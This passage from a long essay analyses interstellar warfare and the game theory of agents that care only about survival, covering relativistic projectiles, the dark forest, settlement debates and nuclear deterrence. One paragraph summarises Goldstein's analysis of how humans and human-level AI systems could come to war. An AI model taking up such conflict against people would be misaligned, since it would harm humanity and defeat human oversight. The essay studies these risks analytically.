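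Wiblin says the defender's advantage comes mainly from how few resources it takes to deflect these projectiles. Vaporising a kilogram of carbon takes only one two-billionth of the energy that each kilogram of the projectile carries. Gwern objects in *Colder Wars* that shattering a billion tons of ice flying at half the speed of light still leaves a billion tons of ice flying at that speed. This is a serious problem at close range, but it hardly matters if the defender shatters the projectile a year before impact, because fragments drifting apart at one kilometre a second would spread over a region 30 million kilometres in radius, and nearly all of them would miss.

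Hitting the projectile at all is harder, because it follows closely behind its own light and, like a habitat, can dodge during the delay. To hit a projectile head-on when it is one light-hour away, a laser at the target has to be aimed using light that left the projectile twenty hours before the hit, when it was nineteen light-hours away. If the projectile has changed its sideways speed by up to 10 metres a second since then, it could be anywhere in a circle 720 km in radius. Filling that circle with enough light to vaporise a one-kilogram ball of carbon would take about 10²² joules, or 100,000 times the energy the projectile carries.

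A laser only one light-second from the projectile would be aiming with a position twenty seconds old. The circle would shrink to 200 metres, and the energy needed would fall to less than a hundredth of the projectile's. Deflection therefore takes little energy only if the defender has lasers stationed far out along every likely path. Millidge recommends outposts well beyond the galaxy's edge, along with clouds of dust, which don't need aiming. At 0.9 of light speed, hitting a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. A thick enough shield might survive that, but the added mass would take more energy to launch.

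The attacker would also try to overwhelm these defences. In Millidge's plan, trillions of projectiles set out long before the lasers fire, so that projectiles and beams arrive together and the beams destroy sensors and defensive lasers just as the defender needs them. This could work against outposts on fixed orbits. If the outposts move at random, the attacker again has to search an enormous volume, and it won't see the result of its first strike for another 2.5 million years.

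### Invaders that have to slow down

An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives, and Millidge's 2025 essay treats this as the fleet's main weakness, because rockets would have to carry all their braking fuel with them and would point a bright exhaust at the enemy for thousands of years. The surviving ships would then face a defender with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

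A ship would not need most of that fuel if it braked by pushing a magnetic field against the thin gas around the target galaxy. The 2025 essay mentions this method but says the friction would reveal the ship, as an exhaust would. Millidge (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, relies on it to slow self-replicating probes at their destination, each with a payload of about a tonne and up to 50 tonnes of shielding and equipment. Launching a trillion 50-tonne probes at 0.9 of light speed would take about 6 × 10³³ joules, which the Sun emits in six months. If each probe had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting past the defences and finding somewhere to grow, about a thousand would succeed.

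He was writing there about settling empty galaxies, and a defended one would be far harder to settle. A 50-tonne probe that brakes over a thousand years loses energy at an average rate of about 180 gigawatts, and some of that energy heats gas that the defender can observe. The probe then has to gather material and build factories while the defender watches for unusual activity. But a single success could matter a great deal, because lasers built inside the defender's galaxy would have delays of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions, removing most of the protection that distance gave. Millidge therefore expects attackers to use replicators after bombardment has damaged the sensor network, and he wants defenders to have enough spare sensors to prevent this.

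### Who is still exposed

Gwern argues nearly the opposite of Millidge, that space favours whoever strikes first. Attackers can approach from any direction, an asteroid can do more damage than a nuclear bomb, and one travelling at close to the speed of light arrives soon after the warning. An asteroid can also carry lasers to defend itself. Even if it loses every exchange with the planet's defences, the attack can succeed if the asteroid lasts until impact. Gwern accepts that defenders would beat a fleet of ships, because they can see it from far away and have a whole planet for armour and cooling.

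Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. Gwern imagines an attack on a planet, which can't dodge, while Millidge imagines one on billions of manoeuvrable habitats. Millidge agrees that a planet is nearly helpless and describes humanity as extremely vulnerable until some people live away from predictable orbits. Life on Earth has been visible for hundreds of millions of years, so he takes the planet's survival as some evidence that no murderous civilisation lives nearby. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the inhabitants of surviving planets can observe that they have been spared.

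An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that Millidge gets his result by assuming two equal sides. The objection goes too far, because an offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack and to defend, and these can differ even when the sides are equal. But the assumption does limit the result, since a civilisation that reaches maturity a million years late could face an enemy whose probes are already in its galaxy. Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, when rival colonisers arrive at about the same time and neither has had time to spread out. After that, he expects the winners to be almost impossible to dislodge.

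A civilisation can also survive a war that kills many of its members. If bombardment destroys one habitat in every thousand each million years, the civilisation can replace them indefinitely, but an agent that lives in one habitat and has no copies has only an even chance of lasting 693 million years. An agent that regards its copies as itself can spread them among the habitats. Distance then removes most of its reason and ability to attack, because it and its neighbour in the next galaxy can't kill each other. This explains peace between agents that fear for their lives, while Millidge's own explanation, that conquest would lose more than it gained, applies to agents that want resources.

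All of this assumes that nothing can travel faster than light. Millidge says that his conclusions can't be relied on if something can. A faster-than-light weapon would remove the delay on which his defence depends. A weapon powerful enough to wreck a whole galaxy would also make dispersal useless, but the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković doubts that such a weapon is possible. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in more than 3,000 Suns converted entirely into energy. It would also take tens of millions of years, leaving the victims plenty of time to prepare.

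Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a powerful enough particle accelerator could start a collapse that spreads at the speed of light, though physicists don't know whether this can happen. An agent that cares only about its own survival would have no use for such a weapon except as a threat, since the collapse would kill the agent first.

### Hiding and the dark forest

In *Post Singularity Earth*, Dai (2002) listed four situations that might follow a singularity: a single superintelligence, several superintelligences that are friendly to one another, violent competition, and peaceful competition, perhaps because defence is much easier than attack. He had seen no convincing argument that any of the four was more likely than the others.

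Robert Bradbury, another participant, thought it futile to attack a civilisation that had advanced nanotechnology and time to build self-replicating weapons, which he called "berserker-bots". The only method he could think of was to throw fairly large black holes at it, which would ruin anything worth taking. Dai inferred that Bradbury was assuming weapons against which no defence was possible. In that case, Dai thought, Bradbury's superintelligences, "MBrains" or Matrioshka brains (computers that run on the whole output of a star), would all hide from one another by wrapping their stars in shells and dumping their waste heat into black holes. From time to time, one would find another without being noticed, kill it and take its resources, and the victim's weapons would be unable to locate the killer.

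Bradbury proposed a way to make such a murder dangerous for the killer. Each mind would keep seeds of new weapons in launchers that fired automatically if the mind fell silent. The launchers would then blow themselves up to destroy any record of where they had aimed. The seeds would drift cold and dark, grow on nearby matter, and watch where the killer took the victim's material. Bradbury wrote that the killer would then have to deal with "very sophisticated fire ants" for the next trillion years.

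Dai answered with several ways to defeat the seeds. The killer could first occupy all the unclaimed matter nearby, leaving the seeds nothing to grow on. It could find hidden stores by surrounding the area with tiny probes, setting off bright pulses and looking for shadows. If it captured one weapon, it might learn how the weapons recognised each other. Or it could turn everything it had seized into spaceships and scatter before the seeds were ready. He conceded that someone would need to calculate how large an area such a search could cover.

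Hiding is the weakest part of the scenario. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about six kilometres across, and thermodynamics limits how much heat a warm object can radiate into something that small. At room temperature the limit is about 340 gigawatts, roughly a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output. To hide the heat of a whole star at that temperature, a mind would need a black hole of more than 30 million solar masses. It could instead hide by using very little power, but it would then lose most of the thinking capacity of a star-sized mind. Its star's gravity would also still affect neighbouring stars, and anyone with an old star map would notice that the star was no longer visible.

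Dai's minds are also easy to kill because each is concentrated around one star. Millidge's defenders give off plenty of heat, but from so many moving sources that a single shot does little damage. Minds that can spread out this way have less need to hide, so Dai's scenario is more plausible if thinking well requires a dense, stationary brain.

Six years after that exchange, the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin made a similar idea famous in *The Dark Forest* (2008). In the novel, every civilisation is like an armed hunter in a dark wood who shoots anyone he detects. Liu gives more reasons for shooting than Dai does: civilisations keep growing while the supply of matter does not, none can be sure of another's intentions across interstellar distances, and a weak one may become strong before anyone can check. Even a civilisation that wants only to survive might shoot for the last two reasons.

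Wiblin and Millidge expect a patchwork of galaxies whose owners leave one another alone, rather than a dark forest. Delay also makes the dark forest less likely. Suppose an attacker 600 light years away notices a young civilisation's first radio signals and fires a laser at once. The beam arrives 1,200 years after the signals left. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. The attacker would then destroy a planet but leave survivors, turning a harmless neighbour into an enemy. Shooting on sight makes sense mainly at short range, or if the attacker targets any planet with life instead of waiting for radio signals.

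In the same mailing-list discussion, Eugen Leitl suggested that an attacker could send self-limiting replicators to every reachable star system, where they would lie in wait and strike any culture that was about to expand. The attacker would not have to wait for signals. This removes the delay, and it is the most worrying version of the idea for a young civilisation. However, the attacker would need to have spread across the galaxy already, and Leitl wondered why anyone able to do that would not have settled it instead.

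Samantha Atkins objected that the others kept assuming distrust, and hoped that such powerful minds would find better ways to live than in permanent fear. Her objection is fair for minds with many aims. Agents that care only about survival would also prefer to live without fear, but they would need some reason to trust one another.

### Would settling space lead to war?

The philosopher Émile (then Phil) Torres thinks humans would create this kind of danger themselves by settling other worlds. Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that evolution and technology would turn colonists into different species with different cultures, which could hardly understand or trust one another. Each would arm to protect itself and alarm the rest. No government could keep the peace, because its orders would take decades to reach even fairly close stars. Torres argued that retaliation would not deter anyone either,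 since a victim with billions of possible enemies could not tell which had attacked. Torres concluded that humanity should put off settling space for as long as possible.

Ćirković begins his reply by arguing that aggression comes from natural selection, and that minds which have left biology behind will probably leave aggression behind too. He adds that plunder would be pointless, because defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, and billions of stars would be unowned and undefended. These are good arguments against expecting greedy or warlike colonists, but they don't address fear, which is the only motive required for Torres's argument and the main motive of an agent that cares only about survival.

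His military argument does address fear. He expects defenders to have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces, unless one side has far better technology. He offers no calculation for this and asks readers to take it with reservations. The figures above support him for attacks between galaxies, but for attacks between stars ten light years apart they support him only if the defenders keep moving and spread out widely. Torres's colonists mostly live on planets.

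Ćirković also argues that staying on Earth is dangerous. People will change and diverge whether or not they settle space, and those who want to kill each other will find it much easier on one planet. If aggressive aliens exist, a humanity that stays at home is an easy target. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the legal philosopher John Danaher similarly asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light years away are doing, and he expects isolated colonies that share no resources to fight less. An agent that hopes to live for billions of years would care somewhat more than Danaher does, since a neighbour at that distance can still reach it, but it should care even more about a neighbour on the same planet.

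The comparison favours settlement, provided the settlers can survive the early period. A colony on Mars is a fixed target that would have a few months' warning of a slow missile and only minutes' warning of a fast one. Settling a few planets would therefore give humanity more places to be attacked from, none of them hard to hit. Safety comes later, when people live in many moving habitats, but Torres is right that a short period of vulnerability could be enough to destroy humanity.

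The most complete defence is to move beyond the reach of any attacker. In the comments on Torres's 2017 post *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, James Miller wrote that if attack proved stronger than defence after a singularity, he would consider moving so far away that no signal from anyone he distrusted could ever reach him. This is possible in principle because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies apart faster than light can cross the gap. Gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so Miller would have to go much further than the next galaxy. A commenter called Dagon replied that Miller would spend much of his possible lifetime travelling, that it would be too late to run once somebody had shown that attack was stronger, and that anyone who went with him would bring the same danger along.

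## Two agents who fear each other

An agent that can't get out of its neighbour's reach has to strike or wait, and the better choice depends on what it expects the neighbour to do. The simplest version is a game between two identical agents who choose once, at the same moment. The payoff is the agent's chance of living through whatever period it cares about:

| | The neighbour waits | The neighbour strikes |
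|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | s | q |
| The agent strikes | p | r |

Peace can be an equilibrium only if s is at least p. If p were higher, an agent would do better to strike its neighbour, even if it were sure the neighbour would wait.

Now let s exceed p and r exceed q, so that each agent does best by doing whatever the other does. Its choice depends on b, the probability that the neighbour will strike. Waiting gives it a survival chance of (1 − b)s + bq, and striking gives it (1 − b)p + br. Striking is better when b is greater than

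(s − p) / ((s − p) + (r − q))

Here s − p is what an agent loses by attacking a neighbour who would have left it alone, and r − q is what it loses by waiting when its neighbour attacks.

Suppose s is 0.95, p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and r is 0.5. Attacking lowers an agent's chance of survival by 5 percentage points if the other agent waits, but waiting lowers it by 40 points if the other attacks. An agent is therefore safer attacking when the probability that the other will attack is above 0.05/0.45, or about 11 per cent. Each should strike even if it is 88 per cent sure that the other will not.

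A steady pair has the same s, but p and q are both 0.6 and r is 0.65. (An attacker does slightly better against a neighbour that is also attacking, because that neighbour has fewer forces left at home.) The threshold is now 0.35/0.40, or 87.5 per cent. An attack still kills its victim 40 per cent of the time, but going first brings almost no safety, so an agent should attack only if it is nearly certain that the other will.

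The signs of the two differences determine which game the agents are in:

| | r is greater than q | q is greater than r |
|---|---|---|
| s is greater than p | Stag Hunt: peace and war are both equilibria. | Both agents wait, whatever they expect. |
| p is greater than s | Both agents strike, whatever they expect. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma if s is greater than r. | Chicken: each wants to strike a neighbour who waits, and to wait for a neighbour who strikes. |

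Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, set out the same four games for states. They call the last one "rope-a-dope", after Muhammad Ali's tactic of leaning on the ropes while George Foreman tired himself out. This game arises only if the defender fights better from a prepared position than on the attack. If attackers have the advantage, the agents are in the left-hand column, and whether peace is possible depends on s and p.

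### Fear of the other's fear

Both the nervous pair and the steady pair are in a Stag Hunt, so neither agent wants to strike a peaceful neighbour. It isn't obvious where even an 11 per cent suspicion would come from. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side takes account of what the other fears. His best-known illustration is an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

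A simple calculation shows how the growth could work in a large population of agents, some more easily frightened than others. Suppose 5 per cent would attack a neighbour whatever they expected the neighbour to do, and each percentage point added to the chance of being attacked frightens another 0.5 per cent of the population into attacking. The original 5 per cent then frighten another 2.5 per cent, who frighten another 1.25 per cent, and so on until 10 per cent attack. If each point frightens 0.9 per cent instead, the total reaches 50 per cent. If it frightens 1 per cent or more, everybody attacks, although 95 per cent would have preferred peace.

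Fear of only one of the agents can be enough to cause war. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a version of the survival game in which each agent is either normal or certain to attack, and each knows how much the other suspects it. Peace is possible only if both suspicions are below the threshold. Suppose everybody knows that the first agent of a nervous pair is normal, but that agent sees a 12 per cent chance that the second is certain to attack. The first agent should strike. The second can work this out, so it should strike too, even if it is normal, and war is certain.

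In Jervis's security dilemma, agents also prepare for war before anybody strikes, and their preparations change the payoffs. Suppose one member of the steady pair buys faster missiles, which cut its neighbour's chance of surviving a surprise attack from 60 to 10 per cent, and its chance of surviving a simultaneous exchange from 65 to 50. The neighbour's threshold falls from 87.5 to 47 per cent, so it will now attack on much weaker suspicion. The buyer may have wanted only to be safer, and would do better in a war, but it now has reason to be more suspicious itself, and perhaps to buy more missiles. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that Edward Grey, British foreign secretary in 1914, described the years before the First World War in much this way.

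Early warning can help prevent attacks. If the victim sees an attack coming in time to launch its own, the attacker gets r instead of p, or 0.5 instead of 0.9 for the nervous pair. An agent should then attack only if it thinks the probability that the other would attack anyway is above (s − r)/(s − q), or 53 per cent. But an agent may also mistake a peaceful move for an attack. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, warning still favours peace between the nervous pair as long as fewer than 47 per cent of peaceful moves look hostile. That is a high tolerance for error in a single encounter, but neighbours who live for thousands of years will have many encounters in which a false alarm could occur.

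### Can peaceful agents recognise one another?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd thought that wars between states that want only security should be rare, because such states can show one another that they are peaceful. They can do this by making a concession large enough that an aggressor would refuse to make it, but small enough that a peaceful state would accept it. Kydd's main example was the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that he would withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe.

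Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. Their subjects were not risking their lives, though, and reassurance is much harder when agents could die.

Suppose one of the two agents plans to attack in any case and wants to survive. Its probability of survival is 0.9 if its neighbour trusts it, because it can attack by surprise, and 0.5 if its neighbour doesn't, because both strike. Being trusted therefore raises its chance of survival by 40 percentage points, and it will copy any trust-winning gesture that lowers that chance by less. Being trusted raises a peaceful agent's chance by 45 points, from 0.5 to 0.95. A gesture that lowers both kinds of agent's chances equally will distinguish them only if it lowers them by between 40 and 45 points. A peaceful agent that makes such a gesture is left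 with a 50 to 55 per cent chance of survival, hardly better than in a war.

States can show peaceful intent without making themselves less safe by giving up money or territory, but this doesn't work for an agent that cares only about survival. Giving up wealth it doesn't need for safety is no loss to such an agent, so a hostile agent of the same kind would do it just as readily.

A better gesture is to scrap something an attacker needs more than a peaceful agent does, such as the weapons for a surprise attack. Gorbachev's tank cuts were a concession of this sort. But the neighbour must be able to tell which weapons those are and check that they are gone, and the gesture is almost worthless if a factory can rebuild them in an afternoon.

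Kydd also showed that two states too suspicious to cooperate in a single encounter may cooperate if they meet twice. Cooperating in the first encounter lets a state learn what the other is like before the second. This works well when a state can survive being betrayed the first time, so the agents would need to start by risking less than their lives.

Any agent that cares only about survival will attack if that is safer, so evidence of a kind character would not reassure its neighbours. They would need evidence that the agent is unlikely to survive its own attack.

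Kydd concluded that tragic wars between security seekers would be a small share of all wars, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that this holds for one encounter but can fail in a long relationship. Better information makes peaceful acts less likely to look hostile, but it also gives an observer more reason for suspicion when one does. Suppose each agent begins with a 5 per cent suspicion that the other is a killer, and one peaceful act in a hundred looks hostile. After a single hostile-looking act, the observer's suspicion should rise to 84 per cent. If only one peaceful act in a thousand looks hostile, it should rise to 98 per cent.

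Much then depends on whether the misread agent learns of the mistake. If it does, it understands why its neighbour has turned hostile and can keep acting peacefully until the neighbour reads its actions correctly. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two normal agents eventually make peace this way. If it doesn't, it sees unprovoked hostility. Even after allowing for the chance that either side has misread the other, it should raise its own suspicion from 5 to about 73 per cent. It responds in kind, the neighbour takes this as confirmation, and the two can remain in conflict for ever.

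In another version, agents remember only the latest act, and peace returns from time to time because everyone realises that an old conflict may have begun by accident. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, who repeatedly fought and made peace after 1851. As misreadings become rarer, each conflict lasts longer, so the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero.

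Political parties can survive a civil war and try again, but an agent killed in the first round can't. Nor can an agent wait for its neighbour to correct a misreading if the mistake leads to a lethal attack. For these agents, the important figure is the chance that a fatal misreading ever happens.

### When each is slightly unsure

Even without killers or misread signals, a small disagreement about the facts can destroy peace. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate two motives for attack. The predatory motive is the gain, p − s, from striking a neighbour who would have waited. The pre-emptive motive is the gain, r − q, from striking a neighbour who is about to strike. When both sides know all the payoffs exactly, peace is possible whenever the predatory motive is zero or negative, however large the pre-emptive motive is.

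They then give each side its own very slightly inaccurate estimate of the benefits of peace. For two equal sides, peace now survives only if s − p is greater than r − q. In the survival game, this means the threshold has to be above 50 per cent.

The figure of one half comes from each agent's uncertainty about its neighbour's estimate. An agent waits only if its estimate of the benefits of peace is above some cut-off. If its estimate is exactly at the cut-off, it can't tell whether its neighbour's is slightly higher or lower, so it puts the chance of a strike at about one half. It will wait only if its threshold for striking is higher than that. More accurate estimates don't help, because an agent at the cut-off is still just as unsure which side the neighbour's estimate is on.

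The nervous pair, with a threshold of 11 per cent, fails this test by a wide margin. Both agents would rather live in peace, and each may be almost certain that the other would too, but the only outcome that survives a little doubt is war. The steady pair passes. (Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that p is greater than r, which isn't true of the steady pair, but raising its p to 0.66 fixes this and leaves the threshold at 85 per cent.)

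Their result also helps to explain why weapons seem to keep the peace in some places and ruin it in others. Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a direct war between the superpowers, and blame semi-automatic rifles for feeding civil wars in Africa. The following figures, with s at 95 per cent throughout, show how both could be right:

| Weapons held by both sides | p | r | q | Threshold |
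|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | 85% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| Intermediate | 80% | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Overwhelming | 10% | 6% | 5% | 99% |

Every increase in weapons makes war more dangerous for everyone, so the predatory motive weakens from one row to the next. Intermediate weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack far more than they hurt the attacker, so they strengthen the pre-emptive motive and the threshold falls below a half. If the victim can still retaliate, overwhelming weapons kill both sides whoever goes first, so there is no advantage in going first.

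Unequal strength can also make peace easier. Suppose a strong agent has a p of 0.9, an r of 0.89 and a q of 0.87, while its weak neighbour has a p of 0.05, an r of 0.04 and a q of 0.03. The strong agent would lose 5 points by attacking, just as each member of the nervous pair would. But its threshold is 71 per cent, because a surprise attack by the weak agent would hardly hurt it. The weak agent's threshold is 99 per cent, because it would almost certainly die in any war.

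Chassang and Padro i Miquel warn that the weak side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. Peace is even less secure between survival-only agents, because the strong agent gives up only 5 points by attacking and may decide that removing a future rival is worth more. Inequality reduces the danger of panic, but not the danger den Otter described, that a leader calmly removes a rival before it catches up.

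### Why rational agents fail to make a deal

War is wasteful, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Baliga and Sjöström quote the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who observed that both sides would be better off if the expected loser compensated the expected winner without a fight. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational sides sometimes can't agree on such a settlement. His main answers were private information and commitment problems, and he treated first-strike advantages as one source of commitment problems.

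Agents that care only about survival can also make deals, although safety is all they want to trade. Suppose an agent has a 0.97 chance of surviving if it strikes (p) and a 0.95 chance in peace (s), so it intends to strike. Its neighbour would then have a 0.1 chance of living. The neighbour could offer to dismantle some of its weapons. Peace would then give the stronger agent a 0.98 chance and the neighbour a 0.8 chance, so both would be better off than if the stronger agent struck.

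Private information can prevent this. The neighbour may have a secret shelter that would reduce the attacker's real chance of survival from 0.97 to 0.6. If the attacker knew about the shelter, no deal would be needed. But an agent without a shelter would also claim to have one, and proving the claim might show the attacker where to aim.

The deal may also fail because neither side can bind itself to it. Once the neighbour has dismantled its weapons, it is easier to kill, and the stronger agent's p might rise to 0.99. The stronger agent was promised only 0.98 in peace, so it would attack. The neighbour can foresee this, so it refuses to disarm. A remedy for this commitment problem has to change what an agent will later want to do, and a sincere promise made today doesn't do that.

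A shift in power creates the same problem even when nobody disarms. Suppose an agent would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it struck today, but its weaker neighbour will catch up next year, and each will then fear an attack by the other. If peace holds after that, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, and if it breaks down, 50 per cent. The agent should strike today if it puts the chance of a breakdown above 11 per cent. The neighbour may sincerely prefer peace, both this year and next, but it can't promise that neither of them will panic once they are equals. The risk of a pre-emptive war next year can therefore lead the agent to start a preventive war now.

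In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and expects both kinds of failure to be unusually likely. AI capabilities are hard to measure, a war would involve new kinds of weapons, and the two sides might analyse the same information differently. AI capabilities would also keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, so each side would expect the terms of any bargain to change. Goldstein leaves out systems vastly stronger than humanity because bargaining theory isn't needed to explain why a vastly stronger side would harm a weaker one.

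First-strike advantages shrink the range of possible deals. Suppose two sides dispute land worth 100, and a war would do each side damage worth 20. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each side can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from striking first and will insist on at least that much. The two demands total 80, so a deal is possible. If the first striker wins 75 per cent of the time, each side insists on 55, and no division of the land can satisfy both because the demands total 110. Survival is easier to share than land, because two agents can both have a 95 per cent chance of living. A first-strike advantage therefore rules out peace between them only when it pushes p above s. Below that point it makes peace fragile, as it does for the nervous pair.

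### Why longer lives may not help

In the repeated games discussed earlier, agents have more to lose from betrayal when they expect a longer future. Dal Bó tested this in the laboratory in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, using Prisoner's Dilemmas that continued for a random number of rounds. A longer expected future reduced opportunism by about as much as theory predicts. This gives some reason to hope that agents with thousands of years ahead of them would be very cooperative.

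But the victims in Dal Bó's games always returned in the next round. If a victory lasts, the two sides are also fighting over future gains. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that agents who care more about the future may then waste more on conflict. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) showed that this concern for the future can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about anything, because winning now brings further advantages later.

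For example, two states might split an income of 100 a year equally, with each spending 20 of its 50 on arms and keeping 30. A war would destroy one year's income, after which the winner would get all 100 a year and need no arms. If each state is equally likely to win, war gives it nothing in the first year and an average of 50 a year after that. Peace is therefore better over two years, by 60 to 50, but war is better over ten, by 450 to 300.

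Laboratory subjects seem to follow this logic too. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) found that subjects were more likely to choose destructive conflict as the future became more important. Tingley found a similar result for bargaining when one side expects to grow stronger. The side that will lose ground has more reason to fight now if it cares more about the future. These findings don't contradict Dal Bó's, because in these games a fight changes what the two sides can do afterwards.

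Killing is the most lasting victory there is. For survival-only agents, a longer life lowers s but need not lower p or r, since a dead neighbour is no longer a danger. Take the neighbour used earlier, which kills with a probability of 0.1 per cent a year, and keep the nervous pair's other figures:

| Period the agents care about | s | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 95% | Stag Hunt, with a threshold of 11% |
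| 100 years | 90.5% | Stag Hunt, with a threshold of 1% |
| 200 years | 82% | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1,000 years | 37% | Both agents prefer war to peace |

In the last row, the agents no longer face a dilemma, because fighting gives each of them an even chance, which is better than living beside the other for a thousand years. For the steady pair, peace remains an equilibrium for longer, but it stops being one after about 510 years.

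If the yearly risk falls quickly enough, s never drops below p and the game remains a Stag Hunt. Long-lived agents therefore have a strong reason to make peace steadily safer, which matters more to them than making it pleasant or profitable.

### Is a large advantage for attackers better than a small one?

Everything so far suggests that agents are worse off the greater the attacker's advantage, but Bressler and colleagues argue that for states this is true only up to a point. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack, and the loser of a war disappears for good, with a payoff of zero from then on. Each unit of an attacker's arms counts for k units of the defender's, so with equal arms the attacker wins with probability k/(k + 1). If both attack at once, each has an even chance of counting as the attacker.

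When k is very low, attack is hopeless and states can keep the peace with few weapons. As k rises, they have to spend more on arms to deter each other, until no amount of spending is enough and war is the only equilibrium. But once k passes 1, further increases make wars cheaper. One reason is that extra arms matter less when most of the advantage lies in attacking. A state that increases its arms by 10 per cent raises its chance of winning an attack by about 2.4 percentage points when k is 1, but by only 0.8 points when k is 10. Wars also end sooner, because Bressler and colleagues assume that each operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(k + 1), which gives an average of two operations when k is 1 and 1.1 when k is 10.

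States therefore do best when defence has a large advantage, second best when attack does, and worst in the middle, where they pay for large armies and fight long wars. Napoleon invaded Austria with 210,000 men and Prussia with 160,000, and beat both within weeks. Against Russia, where distance and poor roads helped the defender, he assembled 685,000 and lost most of them. A quick conquest can also end arms races by leaving only one state. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where siege cannon and permanent armies helped three successive warlords unite the country by 1600, after more than a century of civil war. They add that a voluntary union would have the same benefit without the war, and that none of this applies if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth having.

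Most of the U-shape disappears for agents who die if they lose any war. When attackers have the advantage, both sides attack, and each wins half the time whether k is 2 or 2,000. Welfare recovers on the right of the U only because spending falls and fighting is shorter. An agent that cares only about survival doesn't care about spending as such, and would put everything it had into a war for its life. Bressler and colleagues find much the same for perfectly patient states. When the cost of a war is fixed, these states arm to the limit, and their welfare never recovers as k rises.

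Shorter wars might slightly improve an agent's chance of survival if long ones can kill the winner too. If each operation carries a 5 per cent risk of killing the eventual winner, an agent's chance of surviving the war is 45 per cent when k is 1 and 47 per cent when k is 10. Unlike the people of a defeated Japanese province, a defeated survival-only agent can't live to enjoy the peace that follows.

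The left side of the U flattens as well, because such an agent doesn't mind an expensive peace as long as it can afford it. What remains is a drop from peace to war, and the survival game shows roughly where it comes. Let the agents have equal arms, and suppose that the winner of a war is safe afterwards. With s at 95 per cent and r at 50 per cent, the thresholds are:

| Attacker's advantage (k) | p | q | Threshold |
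|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 63% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 19 | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The nervous pair are two agents in a world where one unit of attack counts for nine units of defence. Peace remains an equilibrium until k reaches 19, so agents who trusted each other completely could stay at peace even if attackers had a very large advantage. But by Chassang and Padro i Miquel's test, peace between agents who are even slightly unsure of each other fails once k passes about 2.6. Between those two values, mutual fear is enough to make the agents fight, even though both would be much safer in peace.

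## Deterrence when no defence is possible

The threat of retaliation can deter attacks even when neither agent can protect itself. Suppose an attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of survival if nobody struck back, and fatal retaliation follows 30 per cent of attacks. The attacker's chance of survival would then be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent.

For the nervous pair, who have a 95 per cent chance of survival in peace, the threshold for striking rises from 11 to 44 per cent, provided retaliation leaves their other figures unchanged. A 39 per cent chance of retaliation would raise the threshold to just over 50 per cent, which is high enough for peace to hold even if each side is slightly unsure of the other's estimates.

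A much smaller risk of retaliation may be enough to deter a calm attacker. If an agent has a 97 per cent chance of surviving an attack that goes unpunished and a 95 per cent chance of surviving in peace, a 3 per cent risk of fatal retaliation makes peace the better choice. But the further ahead the agent looks, the higher the risk must be. If its neighbour has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing it each year, its chance of surviving in peace drops below 63 per cent after about 462 years. The 30 per cent risk of retaliation would therefore deter an agent looking four centuries ahead but not one looking six centuries ahead, unless deterrence also made the neighbour less dangerous.

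### What nuclear deterrence needs

Nuclear deterrence works only if some of the victim's weapons would survive an attack, the victim would know who attacked, and the attacker believes the victim would retaliate.

The first requirement is that a substantial part of the arsenal would survive an attack, which matters more than the arsenal's size. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in November 2025. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at once. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each, it will sink all ten only 35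 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent, at least one will escape in about one attack in ten.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

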